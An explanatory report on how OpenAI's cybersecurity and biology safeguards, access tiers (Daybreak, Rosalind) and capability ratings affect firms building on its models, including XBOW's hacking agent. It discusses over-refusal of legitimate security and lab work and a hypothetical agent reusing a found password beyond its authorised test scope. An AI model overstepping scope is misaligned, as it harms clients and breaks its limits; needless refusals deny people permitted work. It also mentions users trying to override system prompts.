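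A firm that fine-tunes a model through OpenAI's service doesn't leave this system, because the company runs safety checks on fine-tuned models as well.

### One suspicious user among 10,000

How much of a product stops working after a suspicious request depends largely on whether the firm tells OpenAI which user sent it. The firm can identify the user by attaching an optional safety identifier to each request. This is a short string that represents one end user and stays the same over time. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends making it from a scrambled username or email address, or from a session number if the user hasn't logged in.

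If one of a firm's 10,000 users keeps asking its assistant for help breaking into other companies' networks, OpenAI can suspend only that person, provided the firm sends an identifier for each user. Without identifiers, OpenAI sees all 10,000 people as a single customer and may suspend them all. A seven-day suspension would then remove 70,000 user-days of access, all but seven of them from people who had done nothing wrong. OpenAI also promises human review and warnings before it suspends an individual user by identifier, but its cybersecurity rules contain no such promise for a whole organisation.

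Identifiers matter even more when the monitoring makes mistakes. If an innocent user had a 1 in 50,000 chance each year of triggering a suspension (an invented figure), a firm with 10,000 users should expect 0.2 false alarms a year. Without identifiers, each false alarm could stop the entire product, so the chance of at least one stoppage in a year would be 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%. With identifiers, the same error rate would mean that one user loses a week's access every five years on average. The real risk without identifiers might be higher, since many users' mildly odd requests could add up to a total that no single user would reach.

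Identifiers don't carry over from one OpenAI interface to another, so a firm whose product has both a text assistant and a voice assistant must send them separately for each. A blocked user can open a new account and get a new identifier unless the firm checks who its users are. OpenAI suggests requiring a login and, where the risk justifies it, a credit card or identity document. Even if a firm sends identifiers, it can lose access altogether if its users keep breaking the rules.

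One objection to sending identifiers is that it lets OpenAI follow individuals who have no contract with it and may not know that it supplies the product. OpenAI's answer is that the firm hashes the email address, turning it into a string of characters that nobody can easily turn back, so OpenAI never receives the address itself. This gives users some protection, but anyone who already has a list of addresses can hash each one and look for matches, unless the firm has mixed a secret key into the hash. The identifier also has to stay the same to be useful, so it links all of one person's requests, and the text of those requests may well reveal who the person is. A firm can decline to send identifiers, but it then risks a general suspension that would affect all its users.

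### Firms whose data OpenAI does not keep

Some customers have an arrangement called Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI doesn't store their requests and answers after processing them. It would suit the insurer, whose files contain medical records. These customers go through largely the same process as others, with identifiers and the possibility of suspension, but OpenAI may also immediately reject a single request that looks suspicious, returning the "cyber_policy" error. This is probably because it can't review the conversation later.

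If the product displays answers as the model writes them, the error can arrive partway through an answer. A clerk would see half a letter and could ask for another. The interruption is a bigger problem if an agent loses access to the model after changing two settings on a server but before changing the third, so the security company would need software that can detect the interruption and undo the first two changes.

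Permission to use OpenAI's models for sensitive security work doesn't include Zero Data Retention, which a firm must arrange separately. According to OpenAI, the firm must also set up Private Safety Processing before a project with Zero Data Retention can use GPT-6 Cyber.

### Trusted Access for Cyber and the Daybreak levels

The same request can come from a burglar or a locksmith, so OpenAI relaxes some safeguards for customers it has checked. Its programme for this, Trusted Access for Cyber, has two levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware, reviewing code and responding to incidents. Red is for authorised attacks, including penetration tests, in which testers break into a system with its owner's permission. Individuals can apply for Blue if they verify their identity and use a physical security key, while Red is open only to approved organisations.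 (A separate programme serves biologists.)

OpenAI sets out what each level changes for each model. For four models whose ratings are public, it looks like this:

| Model | Cybersecurity rating | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
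| GPT-5.6 Cyber | High | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Critical | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval for this model |

A customer can't work out the access rules from the rating alone. Astra is rated Critical, but any ordinary customer with access to it may use it with standard safeguards, while GPT-5.6 Cyber is rated only High and is closed to everyone outside Red. The difference lies in how readily each model helps with an attack. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports the results of an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests, or 2.0% with Blue access, and GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95.0%. OpenAI had rated both models High, and found that the specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber had improved on some tasks but not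 by enough to reach Critical.

The test counts how often a model responds to a request and gives little information about how good the response is. Even so, the gap between 1.5% and 95% matters much more to the security company than the rating the two models share. It also shows that Blue would help little with the company's main business, because Blue mostly relaxes the automated screening around the model and leaves in place the refusals that OpenAI trained into the model itself.

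Blue approval covers only a particular person or service, workspace or API project, model, and product surface, such as the API or Codex. Red requires an additional approval. Both levels are off until an administrator turns them on, and the default project that comes with an API account isn't eligible. Suppose the security company gets Red approval for its research team's API project. A colleague who sends the same request from the company's default project gets the standard safeguards, and so does a researcher who uses ChatGPT in a workspace where nobody has enabled Red. GPT-6 Cyber also works only from network addresses that the company has registered.

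Buying more from OpenAI doesn't help, since no contract or purchase guarantees approval.

### Reselling security services

OpenAI forbids customers to resell Daybreak access, embed it in a product, relay requests through it or use it for customer-facing traffic. In managed workspaces, which are accounts that a company administers for its staff, only approved internal users and workflows may have trusted access, and the company can't extend it to customers or third parties.

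The security company's options depend largely on who operates the agent. If clients log in and launch it themselves, the company can't run it on Daybreak under an ordinary approval. It can sell the same agent on GPT-5.6 Sol with standard safeguards, but the model would probably refuse many of the steps that clients are paying for. If the company's own staff run the agent against a client's network and deliver a report, the work looks permissible, because OpenAI lets its customers test systems they don't own if they have explicit authorisation. But OpenAI also treats this kind of service as a matter for its partner programme, so a firm that offers it commercially would be wise to get written confirmation from OpenAI that it is allowed.

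The Daybreak Cyber Partner Program is the official exception to the ban and takes two forms. In a product integration, the partner builds approved abilities into a product with a restricted workflow and selected outputs. In a managed service, the partner's trained staff operate the model and the client receives only the outcome. According to a press release carried by Pipeline, partners can use Blue or Red depending on the work, with safeguards that may include identity checks and a defined scope for each test. Akamai, a large internet security company, is a member. OpenAI does not promise applicants a place, access to a model, or a date by which they can sell anything.

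A bank that wants to run the agent itself might apply for Daybreak in its own name, since it would be testing its own network. The security company would then supply only the software, and the bank would hold the approval. This would make the product harder to sell, however, because every client would have to pass OpenAI's review before it worked properly.

### What OpenAI leaves to the deployer

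Trusted Access decides who may use which model. It doesn't configure the customer's tools or determine which systems an agent may touch. If an agent can take sensitive security actions, OpenAI tells the deployer to do the following:

- Check every tool call (each action the model proposes, such as running a command) against the authorised scope before it happens, and refuse anything outside it.
- Hold ambiguous or high-risk changes until a person approves them.
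- Limit which files and networks the agent can reach, using controls that don't depend on the model.
- Keep audit logs.
- Block the action if the reviewing system is unavailable.

Suppose a client authorises a test of its staging server, a private copy of its website for trying out changes. The agent finds an administrator's password there that also opens the live customer database. A capability test would count using that password as a success, but on the client's network it would breach the agreement and might be a crime. OpenAI's monitoring is unlikely to catch it, because OpenAI doesn't have the agreement and the login command looks like any other. The company's own scope check should refuse the command, and a network rule should block the connection if the check fails.

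OpenAI has tried to build some of this restraint into the model by training GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope that researchers set, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. But someone still has to set the scope, and training is weaker protection than a closed network port. Security executives interviewed for *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (Alspach, 2026) argued that businesses can no longer assume that a provider's built-in safeguards will meet their needs. Those executives have an interest in saying so because they sell security products and services, but OpenAI's own instructions support their argument.

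An API customer therefore receives mainly the safeguards among the five parts of a threshold, and the monitoring they include does little about an honest user whose agent goes too far. OpenAI decides who loses access, while the deployer decides what the agent may do and has to explain any damage to the client.

OpenAI has proposed that governments make part of this division a requirement. Its proposal of 21 October 2026, which drew on its investigation of the Hugging Face breach, would require frontier developers, inference providers (such as cloud hosts), deployers and users to secure the systems they control. For the security agent, this would presumably make OpenAI responsible for its models and research systems, a cloud host for its servers, the security company for the agent and its passwords, and the bank for its network.

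Control is a sensible basis for dividing responsibility, since a party can only secure what it can change. The division is harder when two parties control the same thing. The security company's software and the bank's permissions both control an agent working inside the bank's network, so each company could fairly blame the other for a mistake. The proposal also suits OpenAI, because it would place legal duties on customers who now have only instructions. But it covers OpenAI too, and the breach that prompted it began in OpenAI's own test environment, where no customer was involved. EU and California law already assign some of these duties.

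### Anthropic, Google and the cloud hosts

Anthropic and Google also give vetted defenders abilities that they withhold from the public. Anthropic's Project Glasswing began in April 2026 by giving a small group of organisations access to Mythos, then its most capable model for cybersecurity. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that by November the project offered vetted users abilities that Anthropic's public models might block. Google had previously emphasised a small, cheap model for repeatedly scanning large amounts of code. It now also lets vetted defenders use its frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, without cybersecurity guardrails through its Fairwind Program. OpenAI does something similar with Astra at the Red level and also trains separate cyber models.

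Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* contrasted OpenAI's plan for wider access with Anthropic's tighter control. That contrast has weakened for the strongest models. OpenAI initially gave GPT-6 Cyber to only a small number of approved Red customers. It had reason to be careful, because researchers had used the model to build working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. That was more than five times as many as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol. Lawfare describes this kind of restricted access as a quarantine that gives defenders a head start, and argues that it is worthless if they waste the time. The practical result for a downstream firm is much the same with all three suppliers, because access to the strongest abilities depends on vetting. A firm that wants to switch suppliers should expect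 to be vetted again.

Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that runs models from several developers, offers GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue and GPT-5.6 Cyber with Daybreak Red, each under its own model name. On OpenAI's own API, GPT-5.6 Sol keeps one name, and the project's approval and settings determine how it behaves. The separate names on Bedrock make it easier for a bank to see from its records which version it used. Because a cloud host adds another party, the bank should also settle before it signs a contract whether Amazon or OpenAI would warn it about a suspicious employee, suspend its account or hear its appeal.

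### When legitimate work looks like an attack

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have run into high refusal rates across frontier models. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards can block legitimate work, but says it is still calibrating them and expects them to affect only a small portion of traffic. It also says professionals can apply for Trusted Access.

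But a small share of all traffic can be a large share of one firm's traffic. Suppose that security work makes up 1% of all requests and that OpenAI's systems flag 0.1% of all requests. If every flagged request were security work, one security request in ten would be flagged. The insurer would hardly notice, but the security company might find its product unusable. Approval reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since even customers with Red access can get the "cyber_policy" error. OpenAI advises them to send support the exact message, the time and the request number, but not the details of the target.

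When OpenAI launched its first safeguards for a High cybersecurity model, it said it planned to move from checking whole accounts to checking single requests in most cases. That would be fairer to large customers, because one doubtful request would no longer slow down or stop their other requests. By November, OpenAI had only partly made this change. Customers without data retention had checks on single requests, but their whole organisation could still lose access.

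OpenAI hears appeals against its own suspensions, and it can make mistakes. After finding a technical fault in its verification process, it removed Daybreak Blue access from the affected individual accounts. It apologised, but those users had to apply again with no guarantee of approval. If a business customer lost access this way, its product would stop working even though the business had done nothing wrong.

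OpenAI's best argument for keeping this power is that a temporary suspension may be the quickest way to stop an attack through its API. Human review and warnings for individual users also reduce the chance of a serious error. A deployer can limit the damage by preparing for an outage. The insurer's clerks could write letters by hand for a week. The security company would need a second model on standby, and would need to get that supplier's approval and test its agent on the model beforehand.

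## Biology products built on a model rated High

OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns whether a model could help a novice make a known biological threat, and few firms build products with such a person in mind.

An insurer and a laboratory software company might both build on GPT-5. The insurer puts a claims assistant on its website, where policyholders ask questions such as whether their policy covers a burst pipe. The laboratory software company's customers are scientists who have not been novices for years. Its assistant helps them plan experiments, reads their results and sends instructions to their robots.

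### A rating without definitive evidence

GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, was the first model treated as High in biology that other firms could build on through the API. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI treated as High in July, was a finished product that OpenAI ran itself. OpenAI acknowledged in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It placed the model "on the cusp" of that ability and chose to treat it as High anyway, as it had with ChatGPT agent.

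The main reason was that OpenAI expected updates to make GPT-5 more capable and wanted the safeguards working before then. In June, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) had given a broader reason. OpenAI's assessments depend on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would get from information to a weapon, and it didn't want to wait for an attack to find out whether those assumptions were right.

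This is reasonable because too much caution from OpenAI gives scientists vague answers, while too little could lead to many deaths. But scientists may have to work with those vague answers for a long time. A firm can't easily challenge the rating by showing that today's model scores poorly, because OpenAI adopted it partly to prepare for the next model.

### The tests and their human baselines

OpenAI tested GPT-5 on several question sets and compared some of the results with those of scientists. The table covers gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons before it answers.

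| Test | Task | Human baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Explain how to fix a published laboratory protocol that contains a serious error (108 questions) | 19 scientists with PhDs: median 42%, consensus 54% | Below both |
| Virology troubleshooting | Select every correct answer to a question about a virology experiment (350 questions) | Experts in the field: median 22.1% | Above |
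| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Answer multiple-choice questions that are obscure to anyone without contacts or hands-on experience in the field | PhD experts: 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% | Between the two |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find the error in an unpublished protocol that a scientist has used (156 questions) | 12 PhD experts: 80th percentile 36.4% | Best of the models tested, one point ahead of OpenAI's older o3 |

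SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that supplied virology questions, also ran its own tests. The model scored 41.4% on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, while human experts scored 22.6% on questions chosen to suit their specialities.

A test's format can change the results a great deal. Anthropic's *Claude for Life Sciences* reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 83% on ProtocolQA, above the 79% human baseline for the multiple-choice version. OpenAI had removed the answer options to make the test harder and more realistic, and every model it tested then scored below the median scientist. If the laboratory company compared the two suppliers' results without checking the format, it might conclude that Claude understands protocols better than scientists do and GPT-5 doesn't.

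The tests also make a different comparison from the one that defines High. They compare a model with an expert, whereas the definition compares a novice who has the model with a novice who has only the tools of 2021. The tests give the model a clear description of what went wrong, which a beginner may be unable to write. They don't measure whether the beginner would notice a bad answer, obtain the right materials or have the manual skill to do the work.

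*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) came closer to the definition by recruiting novices to work with help from AI. Ten people from non-technical backgrounds answered written and multiple-choice questions, and 47 with technical backgrounds did coding and agent tasks, typically one each. All the work was done on a computer, so the study couldn't measure practical skill either.

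### Novices in a real laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group had the internet without AI models, and the other also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They got safety training but no protocols, and had to work out which materials they needed.

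The design fits OpenAI's definition fairly well. Most participants were undergraduates, half of them from biological fields, and the internet without language models is a reasonable approximation of the tools available in 2021.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Too few people succeeded for the trial to measure AI's effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

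Other results suggest some benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, though this difference also fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

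The models were least useful in molecular cloning, where they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. These findings are hard to reconcile with the virology scores unless much of the difficulty lies in things the question sets don't test.

The trial supports OpenAI's description of its mid-2025 models as borderline, but it is weak evidence about the models that firms use now. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), GPT-Rosalind, a life-science research model launched in April 2026, made its most notable gain over GPT-5.4 on a test of designing materials for molecular cloning, which is close to the weakness that held the novices back. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) made a stronger claim, that the Fable 5 model can outperform experts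 on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious actor significant help.

### A claims assistant with an open text box

The insurer's business has little to do with the threat model, but visitors to its website can still send text to GPT-5. The insurer can instruct the model to answer only questions about claims, but that instruction is just more text in the model's input, and a visitor can try to override it. OpenAI trains its models to put a developer's instructions above a user's, and tests them on this because users try to get around such instructions.

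The text box probably adds very little danger, since anyone who wants to ask GPT-5 about pathogens can open ChatGPT. OpenAI's protections also cover all gpt-5-thinking traffic, whichever product it comes from. The first protection is training, after which the model responded safely to 92.1% of difficult prompts from testers with biology doctorates. To catch the remaining unsafe responses, OpenAI uses a fast classifier that identifies conversations about biology and a reasoning model that then determines whether the user may see the answer.

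The insurer's website could still attract someone who wants to stay anonymous, because a policyholder may not need to log in. The insurer can deal with most of this risk cheaply by replacing the text box with a form, using a small filter to reject questions unrelated to insurance, or choosing a model rated below High, if one writes the letters well enough. None of these measures requires knowledge of biology, and each would also reduce the chance that a stranger's questions lead OpenAI to restrict the insurer's account.

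### A laboratory product for experts

Help to novices is the wrong measure for the laboratory company, because its customers already know how to grow cells and the company wants the model to make them better at their work. OpenAI's Critical level covers experts, but only if the model enables them to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Neither the High nor the Critical definition therefore covers an expert who gets help with a known threat.

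OpenAI noticed this gap. Experts who advised on its threat model raised the additional concern that a model could help other experts with known threats, and OpenAI added safeguards against this before launching GPT-5. The safeguards therefore cover more than the High definition does, and the extra part is the one that most concerns the laboratory company.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", in the words of CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Some requests reached Claude through a platform that served many life-science researchers, including virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. The researchers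 had disguised the purpose of their work, which is hard to detect in biology because any single request can look legitimate.

The laboratory company runs the same kind of platform. It may know which institution a customer belongs to, what the customer ordered last month and whether today's request fits the project. The model's developer may see only questions from one business account. Checking customers and watching for odd patterns would therefore do more good here than testing again whether the model helps beginners.

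### Connecting the model to equipment

The Critical threshold also covers a model that, once connected to laboratory equipment, could make a biological threat without human help. A model might meet this condition before any customer has connected it to a robot. But the downstream firm chooses how the equipment is arranged, and OpenAI can't test every arrangement.

GPT-5 seemed far from this level in August 2025. SecureBio tested how well a version without refusals could automate a common DNA-assembly task on a laboratory robot. It scored 0.15, while o3 and the human baseline both scored 0.22. SecureBio took this as a sign that the model could only partly support automation. The result is for one model on one robot, and the laboratory company's own software is designed to do better.

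The company can roughly estimate how close its product is to Critical by listing the steps that still need a person. If a scientist orders the materials, loads the samples and approves each run, the cycle stops three times. A product update that automated the ordering and loading would leave one stop, without any change to the model. Most automated laboratories would still be far from Critical, because a robot that processes blood samples isn't making a biological threat. A system flexible enough to carry out almost any procedure a user describes would be more worrying.

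The company could sensibly limit the model to a list of approved procedures, require a person to approve anything new, and enforce both rules with software that the model can't alter. When OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risk, it documents the foreseeable conditions under which its justification may stop holding. The company has good reason to ask OpenAI whether connecting the model to laboratory equipment is one of them.

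### Legitimate work that the safeguards block

OpenAI divides biological content into three groups. It trains its models to refuse all help with weapons and lets them give general scientific explanations. The group in between, which it calls high-risk dual-use biology, covers meaningful help in designing, modifying or growing self-replicating biological agents. Much vaccine research falls in this group. By default, the models discuss such work only in general terms and withhold step-by-step instructions and troubleshooting, so the public version leaves out much of what the laboratory company's customers would pay for.

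OpenAI's reasoning monitor also makes mistakes. OpenAI tested it on a deliberately hard set of conversations, including borderline ones. The monitor caught 83.8% of the content it should have, but about 35 of every 100 conversations it flagged were acceptable. OpenAI accepted the false alarms to miss fewer dangerous answers. The error rate on ordinary traffic may be quite different, but a virology laboratory's daily questions probably resemble the hard set more than most customers' questions do.

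If OpenAI blocks a biology request that its policies allow, it suggests that the user focus on safety, prevention or analysis and leave out procedural details that aren't needed for that purpose. This may help a student, but a scientist who wants to know why a procedure failed has to describe the procedure.

Anthropic's blocks were broader. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported that Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to an older, less capable model, and that this brought a swift backlash from AI researchers. In August, Anthropic refined the classifier and cut these diversions by about 85% in its tests. The change mainly helped students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the older model, Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that Fable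 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

For a laboratory product, diverting a question to another model can be worse than refusing it. If Fable answers one question about an experiment and Opus 5 answers the next, the quality of the advice may change halfway through. The company would need to record which model gave each answer, especially if its customers have to justify their methods to a regulator.

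These figures come from the developers, and none of them measures the share of legitimate laboratory work that fails. The laboratory company could estimate that share by running a few hundred typical customer questions through the product before launch.

### Access programmes for life scientists

OpenAI announced a special access programme for life-science research alongside its first High models. *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers. The programme is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with OpenAI, which considers their biosafety, security and what they intend to do. Approved users get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but OpenAI still blocks help with weapons and monitors for abuse.

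Organisations can also apply through an online form, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, which covers its general models. The terms put a good deal of responsibility on the customer:

- It may use the access only for the research described in its approved application.
- It must name someone to oversee the access and watch for insider threats.
- It must report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours.
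- It must cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a successful claim over use that broke the terms.

OpenAI can suspend access without a refund whenever it considers this necessary.

OpenAI has a separate application process for GPT-Rosalind, its most capable biology model. It initially offered the model only to qualified business customers in the United States, but since September 2026 has offered it to eligible organisations worldwide. Organisations must conduct legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit access to approved users in a secure environment.

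OpenAI wrote these conditions mainly for organisations that do their own research. A pharmaceutical company could meet them easily enough, but it is less clear how they apply to the laboratory software company, whose users work for other organisations. As with the security agent, each customer might need its own approval. Trusted developers who build biodefence tools have a clearer route, because OpenAI sponsors their access to GPT-Rosalind under *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

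Anthropic's equivalent, the Life Sciences Verification Program, gives life-science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology work. Anthropic's short description of the programme doesn't mention Fable, so a laboratory product built on that model might have to switch models to benefit. *Claude Mythos 5.2* directs researchers to the same programme for advanced capabilities, and Anthropic limits Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations.

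Vetting shows that a customer is trustworthy, but it doesn't make the developer's risk assessment more reliable. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, published on the forum LessWrong, criticised Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risk for relying largely on subjective evidence. Anthropic had given outside reviewers a near-final version of the model to assess several other risks, such as autonomy. It disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risk, so an approved laboratory would have to take its conclusion largely on trust.

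### Specialised biological models

Some of the most useful models in biology are trained on biological data, such as genetic sequences or protein structures, and predict or design molecules rather than answer questions in ordinary language. A novice might get nothing from such a model, so a threshold based on help to novices could miss one that would be valuable to a malicious expert. The model may also be too small to count as a frontier model under rules based on training compute, and its developer may be a university group with no safety framework. Carter and Butchello (2026) warn in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* that some of these tools could make it easier to engineer dangerous pathogens, and they propose several tiers of access. More than 100 scientists have called for tighter controls on the sensitive data used to train such models, according to Axios' *OpenAI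 launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026).

A laboratory product may well combine a specialised model with a general one that chooses the settings and explains the output. The general model could let someone use an expert's tool that they couldn't have used alone. OpenAI has looked at this possibility. It hired 19 biologists to attack GPT-5 through the API, chose about half of them for their background in computational biology, and asked that half to concentrate on using the model to speed up work with biological design tools. But it tested GPT-5 only with the tools those biologists chose, so a laboratory company that adds a different one would have to test the combination itself.

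## XBOW's hacking agent and the rating of GPT-5

Security firms also add their own tools to general models. One of them, XBOW, sells automated penetration testing, in which AI agents look for weaknesses in a customer's website and prove that they can exploit them. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, rating it below High for cybersecurity and about level with its older model o3. Eight days later, XBOW announced that GPT-5 had doubled its agent's performance.

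### Two engines in one platform

In *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, XBOW's de Moor and Ziegler (2025) compared GPT-5 with the company's best previous engine, which combined Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini models.

| | Sonnet and Gemini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on XBOW's internal benchmark | 55% | 79% |
| Share of the other engine's vulnerabilities found in a single run | 23% | 70% |
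| Median steps to a working exploit | 24 | 17 |
| Live targets compromised in the same time | Baseline | Nearly twice as many |

The live targets were production systems from HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outsiders to look for flaws. The agent had much less time than in a full penetration test. On the internal benchmark, "doubling" describes the drop in failures better than the rise in successes, because the failure rate fell from 45% to 21% while the success rate rose by less than half.

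XBOW changed the model and kept the platform, so its figures measure what a better model adds to the platform. But De Moor and Ziegler concluded that the platform had unlocked abilities that GPT-5 didn't show on its own. To test that, they would have had to run GPT-5 on the same targets with and without XBOW's software. They contrasted their results with OpenAI's, but OpenAI had used different targets and scoring. XBOW also sells the platform, so it benefits if customers believe that a model alone isn't enough.

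XBOW's figures don't compare GPT-5 with o3 either, although o3 was OpenAI's point of comparison. GPT-5 could have beaten Sonnet and Gemini without being better than o3, if o3 would have beaten them too. This is unlikely, since De Moor and Ziegler mention that they "didn't get much joy out of o3". Firmer evidence comes from Pattern Labs, a security testing company since renamed Irregular, whose results OpenAI published in GPT-5's system card. GPT-5 solved several challenges that o3 had failed, and did better on those that both could solve. OpenAI's in-house tests therefore very probably missed a real difference between the two models.

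The scoring may be one reason. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times and scored the model on its chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts. Suppose one model succeeds in 30% of its attempts and another in 60%. Over 12 attempts, the first has a 98.6% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7^12) and the second almost 100%, so their scores would be nearly the same. De Moor and Ziegler report that GPT-5 found vulnerabilities more consistently. Improvements of that kind tend to have little effect on this score.

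The scoring doesn't explain GPT-5's poor results on OpenAI's cyber range, a simulated network on which the model must carry out an operation from start to finish. Without hints, GPT-5 solved none of the five scenarios in 30 attempts at each. A smaller version of the model solved one of them twice, and OpenAI thought this was probably because the full model's runs were typically shorter. Irregular's *Evaluating GPT-5's Cybersecurity Capabilities* describes the model finding the right approach and then failing to act on it. A platform like XBOW's, which sends many agents at a target from different angles, might well correct both faults, but nobody tested this.

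### Whether the agent met the High definition

The second route to High is automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice, and XBOW's agent came fairly close to it. The agent attacked production systems without human guidance. According to *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks. Here's What the Industry Gets Wrong* (Ziegler, 2026), the company had submitted more than 1,060 vulnerabilities through HackerOne by March 2026, and people checked the findings only before submission.

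Still, XBOW's August results don't show that the agent met the definition. They mainly concern web applications, and XBOW didn't report how severe the flaws were or how well the targets were defended. The agent also works within a scope agreed for each test. Ziegler concedes that this is different from a full attack, in which an intruder spreads through a network, stays there and steals data. Pattern Labs had judged that GPT-5 didn't reach High by either route. The model had solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones.

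Treating the agent's ability as GPT-5's is also a problem, because the agent was already finding flaws in production systems with Sonnet and Gemini. If the GPT-5 version qualified as High, the earlier version might have qualified too, and no rating of a single model would have revealed that.

OpenAI had warned in the system card, as in its framework, that the results "likely represent lower bounds on model capability". De Moor and Ziegler quote the warning and say they don't dispute OpenAI's assessment, so the two companies disagree less than XBOW's headline suggests. But OpenAI also promises in its framework to test with the best available scaffolding, and XBOW probably had better scaffolding than OpenAI used. OpenAI could reply that XBOW's platform is private and most attackers don't have one like it, though a well-funded group could build one.

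### How GPT-5.3-Codex came to be treated as High

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains how the company arrived at its first High rating for cybersecurity, in February 2026. OpenAI studied past incidents that caused severe harm by either route to High and found that they all required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It matched each skill with a benchmark.

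| Benchmark | Skill | How OpenAI scores it | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional capture-the-flag | Finding and exploiting flaws | At least one success in 12 attempts | Isolated skills and attack paths fixed in advance |
| CVE-Bench | Consistency | Average success in single attempts, over three tries | Web applications only |
| Cyber Range | Complete operations | At least one success in 16 trials of each scenario | Weaker defences and less clutter than a real hardened network |

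GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three benchmarks. It solved 12 of 15 scenarios on the cyber range, or 80%, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. The two models tied on capture-the-flag and were close on CVE-Bench, where GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex 87%. OpenAI ran 34 CVE-Bench challenges three times each, so that gap is about three attempts out of 102.

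A model passes a scenario if it succeeds in one of 16 trials, so the 80% is not its success rate per attempt. A model with a 5% chance of success in each trial would still have a 56% chance of passing. This is a sensible way to find out whether an ability exists, since an attacker can also try repeatedly, but a firm that wants to know how often its product will work needs the success rate per attempt.

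OpenAI calls passing all three benchmarks "necessary but not sufficient" for High. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could no longer rule that level out. The benchmarks therefore serve mainly to exclude models from High. If a model fails one, OpenAI has reason to think the model lacks a skill that serious attacks need.

Better scaffolding can undermine that reason. A model that fails because it loses track of a long task may pass once software keeps track for it. A firm that builds agents should therefore be more cautious about relying on a rating below High, such as GPT-5's, than on a High rating. Scaffolding may also make a High model more dangerous, but that model already has the stronger safeguards.

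### Irregular's results and the problem of mixed scaffolding

Irregular also tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI, running it in the command-line version of Codex. For comparison, it ran the older GPT-5.2-thinking in its own scaffolding. The same system card gives the average success rates:

| Type of challenge | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.2-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attack | 86% | 68% | 100% |
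| Finding and exploiting flaws | 72% | 75% | 80% |
| Avoiding detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |

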